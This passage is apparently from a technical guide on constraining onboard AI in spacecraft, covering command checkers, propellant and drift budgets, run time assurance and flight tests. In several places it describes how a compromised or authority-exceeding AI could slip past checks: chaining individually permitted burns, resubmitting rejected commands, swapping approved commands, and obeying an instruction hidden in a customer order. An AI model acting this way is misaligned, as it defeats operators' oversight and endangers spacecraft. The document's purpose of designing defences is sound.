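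The 65% threshold comes from adding up what the bounds permit. Suppose the battery holds 80 watt-hours, the camera draws 40 watts, the transmitter draws 20 watts, and the solar panels cover everything else. Just after a pass, the charge reading freezes at 65%, and the scheduler goes on working as if nothing had changed. In 4.2 hours, the rate limits allow 15 images, or 30 minutes of camera time, which use 20 watt-hours. They also allow 36 minutes of transmission, which use 12. Together, that is 40% of the battery. If safe mode needs 20% in reserve and the reading may have been 5 points too high, then

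$$20\% + 25\% + 15\% + 5\% = 65\%.$$

If the camera and the transmitter have separate thresholds, each command might look safe even though the two together would empty the battery reserve. The calculation doesn't protect against an attacker who makes a nearly empty battery look full, so the satellite also needs a low-voltage cut-off in hardware.

All the bounded permissions also expire 72 hours after the operators last renewed them. The satellite then points its panels at the Sun and waits. An attacker who jams the uplink for three days can therefore stop the imaging, but can't keep a compromised scheduler at work indefinitely. ECSS has each mission set how many days the spacecraft must continue normal operations without contact. If that is more than three days, the operators need a longer expiry or a simple stored schedule that takes over from the AI.

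### Why a limit on each burn is not enough

Even a burn of one centimetre per second, like the smaller push in the threat model, sets a satellite drifting steadily off course.

 The standard equations for small departures from a circular orbit show why. Let $x$ be the satellite's height above the position it would have had without the burn, $y$ its distance ahead of that position, and $n$ its angular speed around the orbit. Then

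$$\ddot{x} - 3n^2x - 2n\dot{y} = 0, \qquad \ddot{y} + 2n\dot{x} = 0.$$

A short forward burn gives the satellite an extra speed $\Delta v$ along the track, so $x$, $y$ and $\dot{x}$ start at zero and $\dot{y}$ starts at $\Delta v$. Integrating the equation for $y$ once gives $\dot{y} = \Delta v - 2nx$. Substituting this into the equation for $x$ gives $\ddot{x} + n^2x = 2n\Delta v$, with the solution

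$$x(t) = \frac{2\Delta v}{n}(1-\cos nt).$$

The height rises and falls but stays bounded. This is the bounded formula that Thummala and colleagues print for the along-track distance. Putting $x$ back into the expression for $\dot{y}$ and integrating again gives the actual along-track distance:

$$y(t) = \Delta v\left(\frac{4\sin nt}{n} - 3t\right).$$

At 500 km, the sine term for a burn of 1 cm/s never exceeds 36 metres. The other term grows by 3 cm every second, or $0.03 \times 86{,}400 = 2{,}592$ metres (about 2.6 km) a day. The minus sign means the satellite falls behind, because a forward push lifts it into a higher, slower orbit. The formula ignores air drag and holds only while the drift is small compared with the size of the orbit.

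DEMETER's figures agree closely with the drift formula. Lamy and colleagues equate the satellite's 11 mm/s cap with a rise of roughly 20 metres in the orbit's average radius. A satellite 20 metres higher falls about 190 metres ($3\pi \times 20$) behind per orbit, or 2.7 km a day. The formula gives 2.85 km, and the difference comes from rounding the rise to 20 metres.

Suppose the policy's only rule is a limit of 1 cm/s per burn. An AI could fire forward once on each of 15 successive orbits and pass the check every time, leaving the satellite 15 cm/s faster and drifting 39 km a day. Alternating forward and backward burns would cause little drift but would still use up the propellant. eoPortal, an online directory of satellite missions, lists DEMETER's total capacity as up to 80 metres per second, enough for some 7,000 burns at the limit. One burn per orbit would empty the tank in about 500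 days, while two a week would take about 70 years.

A policy for thrust therefore needs two running totals:

$$\sum_i |\Delta v_i| \le B, \qquad \left|\,3\sum_i \Delta v_i\,(t-t_i)\right| \le D.$$

The total on the left limits propellant use, whatever the direction of the burns. The one on the right adds up the drift from burns at times $t_i$ and keeps the satellite within a distance $D$ of its planned position. The checker should calculate the drift as far ahead as the operators' response time, because a burn that looks harmless now may break the limit before anyone can correct it. The budget should also cover any seven consecutive days. If it resets every Monday, the AI can use one week's allowance on Sunday night and the next a few hours later.

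### How much authority to delegate

Tight limits can stop a spacecraft from protecting itself. After controllers moved DEMETER away from Essaim, a formation of four satellites, its autonomous control took about four months to bring it back. CNES found faster strategies for later returns, but the 11 mm/s cap still limited how quickly DEMETER could return. In December 2006, a magnetic storm changed the drag so abruptly that the software's consistency checks rejected all new data and cancelled further burns. CNES was relying on those burns at the time to keep DEMETER clear of Essaim. Controllers fixed the problem with a single reset command from the ground, which a satellite out of contact would not have received.

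An emergency might require more authority than the policy gives the AI. Suppose the imaging satellite must move 1 km along its track within 4.2 hours, before its operators can respond. By the drift formula, it needs a burn of about 2 cm/s, twice the policy's limit. If the operators raise the limit and let the AI fire without approval, a compromised AI could use the same burn to push the satellite off course by more than 5 km a day, perhaps into the path of another satellite. False alarms would also waste propellant on unnecessary maneuvers.

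Much of this conflict disappears if the urgent action doesn't need the AI's judgement. Fault protection can respond to a low battery with a fixed rule. Collision warnings often come days ahead, so operators can approve an avoidance burn in advance and upload it with the conditions for its use. The AI can choose whether and when to use an approved burn, but it can't create a new one. This leaves a small risk of a sudden danger that nobody prepared for. For a commercial imaging satellite, accepting that risk is probably better than giving the AI unrestricted use of the thruster.

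The AI can be given more freedom to issue commands whose effects are reversible. In *Autonomy On Orbit*, Durrett relays an example from John Horack of Ohio State University, who helped build NASA's Compton Gamma Ray Observatory. When an automated network reported a gamma-ray burst, some other spacecraft turned their telescopes towards it without waiting for human instructions. A false alarm wasted some observing time. Horack considers satellites that encourage a military strike a wholly different matter.

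### The military "authority architecture"

*Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, a 2026 proposal for the US Space Force published in The Space Review, addresses that harder case. It recommends that doctrine define the thresholds beyond which a satellite may decide for itself, and who is responsible for its errors. It also recommends that manufacturers build in hardware locks and other constraints from the start, and that each satellite record every decision it makes without human approval in a tamper-proof log, which commanders would audit once contact returns.

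The opening scenario, in which an early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit has seconds to evade an approaching object, is weak. The delay in human control would come mainly from the time people need to understand the threat and obtain approval, not from the signal delay that the scenario blames. A signal reaches that orbit in about an eighth of a second. Autonomy also wouldn't help much with so little time. To move 1 km in 10 seconds, a satellite would need to gain 100 metres per second, more than DEMETER's entire propellant supply could provide. But if the object closes at 10 metres per second from 100 km away, operators have nearly three hours.

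The case for delegation is much stronger when an adversary jams the link, which The Space Review also mentions. Approval can't reach the satellite then, so only rules loaded in advance can govern it. The proposal's thresholds are in effect state bounds and have the same weakness. An adversary who can fake a sensor reading can provoke a manoeuvre by making a harmless object seem to cross the threshold, and one who learns the threshold can stay just below it. Thresholds for military action therefore need independent sensors, along with rate limits and budgets that hold even when the sensors are wrong.

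Auditing the log later is a reasonable safeguard for commands such as turning the spacecraft or taking an image. It can't replace limits on irreversible commands, because it can't recover propellant or undo a collision, so the hardware locks are the more valuable part of the proposal. The log's cryptographic protection stops later changes, but a compromised computer can still record false inputs and sign them correctly. The flight software should therefore write the log from its own copy of the data. The article gives no numerical thresholds and reports no test, so it is best read as a list of requirements.

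### Who remains responsible

The Space Review holds that commanders can delegate operational independence to a satellite but not command responsibility. The same principle applies to civilian operators. An AI can't pay damages or lose a licence, so the organisation that gave it authority has to answer for how the AI uses it. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states bear international responsibility for national activities in space, including those of private companies.

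Responsibility within the organisation should follow the decisions people made. Whoever signs the authority policy is responsible for its classes and bounds, even if a burn within those bounds turns out badly. The engineers who build the checker are responsible if a command that breaks the policy gets through. Operators who approve a burn are responsible for that approval, provided they had the time and information to refuse it. A supplier may be liable for a defective model, depending on the contract, but the organisation still chose how much authority to give the model.

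Investigators can apply these rules only if they can reconstruct the decision. Phillip Cunio of George Mason University told Durrett that operators should want as much traceability as they can get, and that people can at least assess an autonomous satellite's inputs and results. He suggests publishing records of incidents that autonomous decisions cause, so that other operators can learn from them. Each entry in the satellite's log should therefore include the version of the policy in force, and the operator should record who signed that policy.

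## Check each command before it is executed

An authority policy protects the spacecraft only if software applies it to every command. The command checker does this on the flight computer, where the AI cannot alter or bypass it. The checker should be small because engineers have to test every branch of its code. If it crashes or runs out of time, it should block every command. Fault protection needs its own route to the hardware so that a crashed checker cannot block the commands that save the spacecraft.

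### One burn, step by step

Suppose air drag has lowered the orbit of the imaging satellite in the policy example. By 13:40 it will be 300 metres ahead of its planned position and gaining 10 metres an hour. At 09:10 the scheduler proposes to correct this with a forward burn of 0.3 cm/s at 13:40. The checker takes the proposal through nine steps:

1. **Source.** The proposal arrived through the AI's own queue with a valid authentication code, so the AI's rules apply and not the operators'.
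2. **Syntax.** The message has the right fields, and each value is in range. A burn of zero or a date outside the current window would fail here.
3. **Permission.** The policy allows burns of up to 1 cm/s after ground approval.
4. **Current state.** The battery is charged, the thruster is at working temperature and the satellite isn't in safe mode.
5. **Remaining budget.** Burns in the past seven days add up to 1.2 of the permitted 2 cm/s. The checker reserves another 0.3, so that a second proposal can't claim the same allowance.
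6. **Predicted result.** In the 4.2 hours that operators may need to respond, the burn moves the satellite back by about $3 \times 0.003 \times 15{,}120 = 136$ metres. Drag moves it forward by 42 metres in the same time. It ends up about 200 metres ahead, inside a limit of 500 metres.
7. **Authorisation.** Nobody has approved the burn, so the checker holds it. Operators see it at the next pass and compare the new orbit with a catalogue of other satellites and debris, which this satellite doesn't carry. At 12:20 two of them approve that exact command.
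8. **Execution.** Shortly before 13:40, the checker repeats steps 4 to 6 with fresh data. The flight software then fires the thruster, and the approval lapses.
9. **Log.** The flight software records the proposal, the outcome of every step, the data behind it and the policy version. It does so as each step finishes, so a crash leaves a trace.

The first three steps use no sensor data, so a false battery or position reading can't affect them. Steps 4 and 6 are only as reliable as the state estimate they use.

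The other two outcomes are simpler:

| Proposal | What the checker finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph a harbour for 90 seconds | The charge is 78%, and the camera has taken three images in the past 95 minutes. Every limit holds. | Accept |
| Turn to a new target at 0.8° per second | The camera is 70° from the Sun at the start and 55° at the end, but passes within 12° on the way. | Reject |
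| Burn 0.3 cm/s forward | Every limit holds, but there is no approval. | Hold for the ground |

A checker that tested only the final attitude would have accepted the turn, and the Sun would have destroyed the detector.

When the checker rejects a command, it returns a short reason code so that the scheduler can plan again. The checker should not repair the command itself, because it would then need its own planner, which engineers would have to test as thoroughly as the AI. It should also count rejections and suspend the AI's authority after a set number, perhaps five in one orbit. A scheduler working as intended rarely needs that many attempts, but an intruder or an AI trying to exceed its authority may keep submitting variants of a rejected command.

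### CAPSTONE: a network designs a manoeuvre and software tests it

The flight test most similar to this example took place at the Moon on CAPSTONE, a spacecraft the size of a microwave oven. CAPSTONE, owned by the US company Advanced Space, launched in June 2022. It makes a small correction up to once per revolution to stay in its elongated orbit. Advanced Space trained a neural network to design these corrections on board (Gardner, Cheetham and colleagues, 2024, *CAPSTONE*).

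*Simulated Onboard Autonomous Maneuver Design for Lunar IceCube and Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter* (Popplewell, Ré and Hanf, 2025) describes how the company's software, NNEP, works. Ground computers solve tens of thousands of examples in which a spacecraft has strayed from its path, and a neural network learns from them which correction to make for each position and velocity. After each navigation update, a separate routine, the Safety Check, simulates the network's future manoeuvres to the end of the transfer or the mission. It compares the simulated path with limits that each mission sets, such as a minimum altitude, a range of orbital elements (the numbers that define an orbit's size, shape and orientation) and a maximum distance from the planned path. It can also check that the thrusters are healthy.

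If the path breaks a limit, NNEP goes into standby and sends the ground a message. On a long transfer, the spacecraft can then coast while operators work out the problem. In a low lunar orbit, it might hit the surface before they finish, so the default there could be a burn to a higher orbit.

On 15 August 2024, Advanced Space (2024) announced two test runs on CAPSTONE but did not say when they took place. Popplewell and colleagues had planned to install the software in early 2024, so both runs probably took place in the months before the announcement. The first failed because of an incorrect file path. The company reasonably counts this as an accidental test of its error handling, but the run ended before the network designed a manoeuvre. In the second run, the network designed a manoeuvre and the Safety Check passed it.

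Advanced Space doesn't report that the spacecraft carried out the manoeuvre. It probably didn't, because Popplewell and colleagues had planned to start with position data from the ground and to limit interaction with other onboard systems. The company also doesn't publish the bounds it checked. Its patent application, *Neural Network Safety Check* (2024), lists approach distance, attitude, deviation in position or velocity, and propellant use, but doesn't link them to CAPSTONE. The application also suggests a fallback that a command checker could use. After a failed check, the spacecraft can switch to a smaller network that is less accurate but more robust, and test that network's answer in the same way.

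One accepted manoeuvre shows that the software runs on a spacecraft computer, but not that the Safety Check would have stopped a bad manoeuvre. Simulation suggests that bad ones occur. Popplewell and colleagues simulated 1,000 flights of Lunar IceCube, a small NASA probe, with the network in control. The probe used an average of 0.111 kg of propellant, against 0.085 kg for the optimised route. It finished an average of 130 km from its target, with a standard deviation of 151 km, so some flights must have missed by far more than the average. NASA lost the real probe before the team could tune the network. NASA ended its own activities on CAPSTONE in June 2026, but Advanced Space still uses it as a testbed, so a flight test with deliberately bad manoeuvres remains possible.

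### ASTRA: a payload that can switch off its host's equipment

ASTRA reverses the usual relationship between a payload and its satellite. NASA's Stennis Space Center built it as a payload for LizzieSat-1, a 100 kg satellite that Sidus Space launched in March 2024. In *ASTRA*, Underwood, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) describe software that reasons from a model of the satellite's power system rather than using a neural network. It runs on a separate processor from the satellite's flight software.

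Version 2.0 contains two programs. The power manager predicts the battery's charge from current loads and planned activities. If the predicted charge is below a limit, the program recommends switching off the least important equipment in a priority table. The vehicle manager then orders Sidus's onboard computer to cut power to that equipment and records what it ordered, why and when. NASA sets the limit above the satellite's own minimum of 27.9 volts, so ASTRA should act before the satellite is in danger.

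ASTRA can issue these orders only in "Vehicle Commanding" mode, which requires permission from Sidus's mission operations director. In its normal mode, it only monitors the satellite and reports to the ground. Other missions could copy this arrangement, in which the AI's computer stays the same in both modes and the host decides whether to accept its commands.

Underwood and colleagues report that version 1.0, which can only monitor, met its main objectives in orbit. They tested version 2.0 on a duplicate unit on the ground and don't report ASTRA sending any commands to the satellite in flight. They don't say whether Sidus's computer checks a command before cutting the power. It should, because a wrong entry in the priority table could make ASTRA switch off something the satellite needs. NASA's software assurance staff classified version 1.0 as not safety-critical and planned to reassess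 later versions, which seems right for software that gains control of the power.

### How JPL checked an AI-planned drive on Mars

In December 2025, the rover Perseverance drove across Mars on routes that Anthropic's language model Claude had planned. It covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and set the *waypoints* at which the rover takes up new instructions.

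Before sending the drive commands to Mars, engineers ran them through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation predicted the rover's positions and any hazards on the route. Neither organisation says whether the simulation caught a mistake.

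The engineers who reviewed the model's plan changed at least one part of it. The model had seen only orbital images, but the engineers also had photographs from the rover's own cameras, which showed more clearly the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor. They divided that part of the route more finely. Anthropic calls the changes minor, but it made the model and has an interest in saying so. JPL's account does not mention them. The review was useful because the engineers had information the model lacked. If the digital twin had used only the same orbital images, it could have missed the ripples too.

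The rover also had AutoNav, its own system for steering around obstacles between waypoints, so a poor waypoint would not necessarily have caused a collision. The drives are good evidence for a ground-based planner whose work people check, but they did not test a language model that issues commands on board.

### What language models add to the problem

A conventional planner receives numerical commands, but a language model receives written instructions that can leave out necessary values. For example, "approach the target slowly" does not specify a speed. One model might choose 1 cm/s and another 10 cm/s, and both would have followed the instruction.

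The model can also invent a parameter. If it is asked to depart after an inspection, it may add a distance of 50 metres that nobody mentioned. The checker accepts the number because it has the right format and is within the permitted range. Only a comparison with the original request would show that the model added it.

Instructions hidden in data are harder to deal with. A customer's imaging order might include a comment that says the battery reserve doesn't apply today. A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably keep them apart, so it may obey the comment. The safest course is to turn outside text into fixed fields, such as coordinates and a deadline, before the planner sees it. A planner that must read free text should have no more authority than the people who can write to it. Neither measure stops a customer from abusing an allowed field, for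 example by marking every order as urgent.

Two systems from Stanford University tackle the first two problems for spacecraft that approach other spacecraft. Takubo, Dwivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous*, present SAGES, and Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues (2026), in *OrbitTAMP*, present a later design. Both put conventional trajectory software between the language model and the thrusters:

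| | SAGES | OrbitTAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the learned model | A complete draft trajectory | A form with the operator's stated wishes; unstated behaviours, durations and waypoints stay marked as blank, while unstated preferences and limits get default values |
| How software makes it safe | An optimiser looks for a nearby trajectory that meets every encoded limit | Planners fill the blanks from a graph of allowed behaviours, then an optimiser computes the trajectory |
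| Protection against misreading | A monitor rejects commands unlike those in the training data | Later stages can't overwrite what the operator specified |
| Tests | Simulated approaches and a free-flying robot in the laboratory | 300 computer-generated commands for a simulated inspection |
| Result | Over 90% of trajectories showed the behaviour the command described | The best models filled in 98% of forms exactly right; a small one managed 75%, or 88% after a verifier prompted it to revise |

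The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the two systems. OrbitTAMP has the better approach to invented parameters, because nobody can mistake a visible blank for an operator's decision. The form should label its default values just as clearly, so that operators can tell them from their own. SAGES treats the operator's waypoints as soft goals and the safety limits as hard ones, so it may produce a safe trajectory that isn't the one the operator asked for.

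Even at 98% accuracy, two commands in every 100 have at least one error in the form. The optimiser won't catch an error that leads to a safe trajectory, such as a departure to 500 metres instead of 50. Operators should therefore read the completed form before they approve anything. The form is much shorter than the command sequence it produces.

Both systems propose a trajectory and verify it. A *propose, verify and authorise* design adds a third step, in which a person or a fixed rule determines whether the spacecraft may fly it. Keeping authorisation separate from verification matters because a trajectory can obey every physical limit and still be unwanted, for instance if it passes close to another country's satellite.

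For now, it makes sense to keep the language model itself on the ground. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Satellite Intelligence*, put onboard memory at about 1 gigabyte on small CubeSat-class satellites and 8 to 32 gigabytes on satellites with graphics processors. The small model in the OrbitTAMP tests has 9 billion parameters, which need 9 gigabytes at one byte each. It might fit on a larger satellite, but fully replacing it over the slow uplink described earlier would take 34 years at 0.72 megabytes a day.

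### Does the evidence for "Glass Box" support its claims?

*Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) proposes a command checker for CubeSats and calls it "mission-critical safety infrastructure" that every autonomous platform in orbit will eventually need. The checker tests each action against six rules, which cover spare power, temperature, battery charge, collision risk, radiation and the AI's confidence. It then approves the action, blocks it, or flags it and substitutes a safe default. Seven more rules govern behaviour over time, including one that keeps the spacecraft in safe mode until someone confirms recovery.

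The paper's worked example has a mistake that a real checker would have to avoid. Three minutes before the satellite enters the Earth's shadow, its AI asks to search an image for wildfires. The solar panels produce 4.20 watts, the other systems use 3.70 and the search needs 0.52. That leaves a shortfall of 0.02 watts where the rule requires a surplus of 0.5, so Glass Box correctly flags the request. It then postpones the search by six minutes, to what Barma and colleagues call the "post-eclipse solar window", but by then the satellite would have been in shadow for three minutes.

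But six minutes later, the satellite would have been in shadow for only three minutes of an eclipse that, according to Lin and colleagues, typically lasts about 30. The panels would produce nothing and the battery would have to supply all 4.22 watts, so the search would run under worse conditions than if it had not been delayed. Barma and colleagues also expect the rule to be met comfortably once the panels produce more than 4.5 watts, although it requires $3.70 + 0.52 + 0.5 = 4.72$ watts. And because the rule compares consumption with solar power alone, every action fails it during an eclipse, including a call for help.

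According to the paper's main theorem, the time a check takes depends on the number of rules and not on the size of the AI model. The confidence rule contradicts this because it runs the model 20 times to measure how much the answers vary, and each run takes longer with a larger model. Barma and colleagues also claim a delay of under 10 milliseconds but leave the measurements to another paper. They report that two verification programs confirmed the seven rules, but they don't print the programs' output. Such a proof could show that the rules agree with each other, but not that they protect the satellite.

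The paper acknowledges part of this, stating that "every result in this paper is architecture and analysis". Its list of rules is a reasonable starting point for engineers writing their own. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claims, and the eclipse example shows that exact formulas can still encode the wrong rule.

### Four ways a check can fail

#### The rule is wrong

A checker enforces its rules even when they are wrong. The Glass Box power rule blocks useful actions when the spacecraft is in shadow, and a rule that tests only the end of a turn lets a harmful turn through. If a burn limit meant in millimetres per second were read as centimetres per second, it would be ten times too high.

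Results so far are discouraging for using language models to translate safety requirements into formal rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations had the right meaning. The benchmark covers general planning problems and may not reflect the newest models, but a person should still compare each rule with the hazard it is meant to prevent.

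The best remedy is to have a second engineer write down which commands the checker should accept and reject, working from the list of hazards without seeing the code. The team then runs these commands through the checker, along with every command from past operations. This finds rules that are too loose or too strict, but not hazards that neither engineer thought of.

#### The state estimate is false

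One false estimate can mislead both the AI and the checker, as in the example of the camera and the Sun. CAPSTONE's Safety Check has this weakness because it starts its simulation from the same position estimate as the network. The checker therefore needs at least one measurement that the AI's planner does not use, in addition to the error margins described earlier. An attacker who corrupts both this measurement and the planner's can still get a harmful command through, but only within the budgets and rate limits.

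#### Something changes between the check and the execution

If the AI can still write to the queue after a command is checked, it can replace an approved burn with a larger one. The checker should copy each proposal into memory that the AI can't write to, check the copy and execute that same copy. A hash of the copy ties ground control's approval to its exact bytes.

The satellite's condition can change while a command waits in the queue. An imaging command may pass the check at 70% battery charge and reach the front of the queue 40 minutes later, when the charge is 58%. Repeating the state checks just before execution catches this. If 1 cm/s of the burn budget remains and two 0.8 cm/s burns are requested together, both will pass unless the checker reserves the allowance for the first before it checks the second. After a restart, the checker should count any reserved burn as used, because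 the thruster may have fired.

These measures narrow the gap but do not close it, because a valve can stick after the last check and conditions can change during a long burn. The flight software therefore has to monitor the burn and be able to stop it.

#### Permitted commands add up to harm

The policy for the imaging satellite has such a gap. Its 65% charge threshold is based on the assumption that the solar panels power everything except the camera and the transmitter. But the policy lets the scheduler turn the satellite so that the panels face away from the Sun. The scheduler can then take and transmit images until the charge falls to 65%, without any command exceeding its limits. If the other systems draw 15 watts, the remaining 52 watt-hours last 3.5 hours, less than the 4.2 hours that operators may need. Fault protection should act before the battery is empty, but the threshold was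 supposed to make that unnecessary.

The checker can close this gap with a limit on the total time the panels spend away from the Sun. More generally, it should simulate the whole queue up to the time when operators can respond, and accept a new command only if the satellite would still have enough power, propellant and pointing control at the end. This works for a scheduler that issues a command every few minutes, because there is time to run the simulation.

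Nobody can test every command sequence in advance. The policy lets the scheduler use five kinds of command without approval. At the rate of the August test, it would issue about 33 commands in 4.2 hours, which allows $5^{33}$, or about $10^{23}$, possible sequences before counting their parameters. Simulating the queue also misses harm that builds up beyond the simulation's time horizon, such as slow wear on a reaction wheel.

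The problem is worse when an agent keeps trying after a rejection. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a checker blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that handled transactions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. They found other unsafe routes instead. The study did not involve spacecraft, and Dantas and colleagues call for replication. Still, it supports the case for suspending an AI after repeated rejections, since an agent that keeps its authority can go on looking for a sequence that the rules missed.

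## Keep continuous control within safe bounds: run time assurance

A neural network that directly steers a spacecraft sends a new torque or thrust command every second or faster, so a command checker doesn't have the minutes it would have to simulate a scheduler's next command. The same command can also be harmless or disastrous depending on the spacecraft's speed and position, so no list of permitted commands can separate safe commands from unsafe ones. For example, a short forward burn that is harmless 500 metres from another satellite may make a collision unavoidable at 5 metres.

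Rejecting commands doesn't work well for continuous control. If a checker rejects an imaging command, the satellite loses an image, but if it rejects a braking command during an approach, the spacecraft keeps coasting towards its target. The safeguard therefore has to send the actuators a safe command in every control cycle, whatever the controller proposes. Run time assurance does this with a filter between the controller and the actuators.

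Fighter aircraft already use run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic collision avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A run time assurance filter doesn't depend on how the main controller works, which makes it attractive for neural networks that nobody can fully verify.

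### The safe set

A spacecraft can obey every rule at this moment and still be certain to break one soon. In the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, the example is a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, but no driver could stop it in time. The tutorial therefore distinguishes two sets of states:

$$C_A=\{x:\varphi_i(x)\ge 0,\ i=1,\dots,M\},\qquad C_S\subseteq C_A.$$

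Here $x$ is the state of the spacecraft: its position, speed, orientation, rotation rate and, if the rules need them, its temperature and battery charge. Each function $\varphi_i$ gives the margin on one of $M$ rules and turns negative when the spacecraft breaks that rule. The *constraint set* $C_A$ contains every state that breaks no rule now. The *safe set* $C_S$ contains only states from which the spacecraft can go on obeying all the rules. Under a suitable controller, the spacecraft never leaves it:

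$$x(t_0)\in C_S \implies x(t)\in C_S \quad\text{for all } t\ge t_0.$$

The size of the safe set depends on the actuators. A car with better brakes can safely approach a wall at a higher speed, and a spacecraft with a weak thruster has to slow down earlier. A monitor that only compares telemetry with limits may react too late unless engineers set those limits well short of the danger.

### How fast may a spacecraft approach its target?

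Suppose a spacecraft approaches a satellite in a straight line and can slow down by at most $a = 0.05$ metres per second squared. From a speed $v$ it needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop. At a distance $d$ of 10 metres, its speed must therefore satisfy

$$v\le\sqrt{2ad}=\sqrt{2\times 0.05\times 10}=1\ \text{m/s}.$$

A spacecraft moving at exactly 1 m/s is then on the edge of the safe set. It can still stop, but only if it brakes at full strength immediately.

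Now suppose the range sensor reads 10 metres when the true distance is 8. The rule permits 1 m/s, and the spacecraft starts full braking at once. After 8 metres it hits the satellite at $\sqrt{1-2\times0.05\times8}$, or 0.45 m/s, even though the software followed the rule.

A bound on the sensor's error restores the margin. If the reading $\hat d$ never exceeds the true distance by more than $e = 2$ metres, engineers can use the shortest distance that fits the reading:

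$$v\le\sqrt{2a(\hat d-e)}=\sqrt{2\times0.05\times8}=0.89\ \text{m/s}.$$

From that speed, the spacecraft needs 8 metres to stop, which it has. The same approach works for disturbances. If an outside force can push the spacecraft towards the target with up to $w = 0.01$ m/s², only 0.04 m/s² of braking is certain, and the limit becomes

$$v\le\sqrt{2(a-w)(\hat d-e)}=0.8\ \text{m/s}.$$

If the software needs a second to react, engineers also have to subtract the distance the spacecraft covers in that second.

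With these margins, the permitted speed is zero when the sensor reads 2 metres or less, so a spacecraft with only this sensor could never dock. It needs a more accurate sensor for the last few metres, or a docking port that can withstand a gentle impact.

### Switch to a backup or adjust the command

Run time assurance can intervene in two ways. A *switching filter* predicts the state one step ahead and replaces the network's command if that state lies outside the safe set:

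$$u_{\text{act}}=\begin{cases}u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted state is in } C_S,\\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The network proposes $u_{\text{des}}$, and the actuators receive $u_{\text{act}}$. The command $u_{\text{b}}$ comes from a backup controller simple enough for engineers to verify.

An *optimisation filter* changes the command as little as possible. It needs a *barrier function* $h(x)$, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. It also needs a model of how the spacecraft moves, in the form $\dot x = f(x)+g(x)u$. The term $f(x)$ describes how the state changes without any command, and $g(x)u$ adds the effect of the command $u$. The *barrier condition* is

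$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha\big(h(x)\big)\ge 0.$$

The gradient $\nabla h(x)$ describes how $h$ changes with each part of the state, so the first term is the rate at which the safety margin grows or shrinks. Engineers choose $\alpha$, a continuous function that is zero at $h=0$ and increases with $h$. The margin can therefore shrink quickly deep inside the safe set, where $\alpha$ is large, but cannot shrink at the edge, where $\alpha$ is zero.

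In every control cycle, the filter solves the problem

$$u_{\text{act}}=\underset{u\in U}{\arg\min}\ \|u_{\text{des}}-u\|^2\quad\text{subject to all } M \text{ barrier conditions.}$$

The set $U$ contains the commands that the actuators can carry out. "Arg min" means the command in $U$ that makes the squared difference from the network's proposal smallest. If the proposal meets every condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

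In the braking example, a suitable barrier function is the distance left over after an emergency stop, $h=d-v^2/2a$. Let $u$ be the deceleration and $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$, with $\gamma=0.1$ per second. The distance to the target shrinks at the rate $v$ and the stopping distance shrinks at the rate $vu/a$, so the barrier condition becomes

$$v\left(\frac{u}{a}-1\right)+\gamma h\ge0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad u\ge a\left(1-\frac{\gamma h}{v}\right).$$

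Suppose the network proposes to keep its speed constant at a distance of 10 metres:

| Closing speed | Distance left after a full stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 7.5 m | The command passes; the network could even speed up slightly. |
| 0.8 m/s | 3.6 m | The filter brakes at 0.0275 m/s², about half strength. |
| 1.0 m/s | 0 m | The filter brakes at the full 0.05 m/s². |

At 0.8 m/s, a switching filter that looks one second ahead would let the network keep the spacecraft coasting until the distance fell to 7.2 metres, then brake at full strength. The optimisation filter acts sooner and more gently.

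The switching filter is easier to build and verify, and suits a spacecraft with one or two dangers and a good backup controller. The optimisation filter is better when several rules apply at once, because it can find a single command that satisfies all of them. But if two rules conflict, there may be no such command, so engineers have to decide before launch which rule to relax.

### Simulated docking, inspection and attitude control

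AFRL and its partners have developed much of the method for spacecraft, and AFRL's 2026 orbital test ran such guardrails in shadow mode. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) sets out four designs for the same simulated docking, combining both kinds of intervention with two ways to define the safe set. An *explicit* filter uses a formula worked out in advance, like the one for braking. An *implicit* filter simulates the backup controller from the current state and checks that the resulting path breaks no rule. The explicit filter needs less computation in flight, but a formula may not exist for a complicated spacecraft. The implicit filter needs no such formula but covers only the period it simulates.

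The simulated spacecraft had a mass of 12 kg and could thrust with 1 newton along each axis. Its speed limit was 0.2 m/s at the target and rose by about 0.4 m/s for every 100 metres of distance, with a separate cap of 10 m/s per axis. For a backup, Dunlap and colleagues defined closed ellipses around the target, on which a spacecraft can wait without using propellant. These "parking orbits" work because the drift in the earlier burn formula disappears if

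$$\dot y=-2nx,$$

where $x$ is the height above the target, $y$ the distance ahead of it and $n$ the angular speed of the orbit. A spacecraft 100 metres above its target at the simulated orbital speed must therefore move backwards along the track at about 0.2 m/s to stay on such an ellipse.

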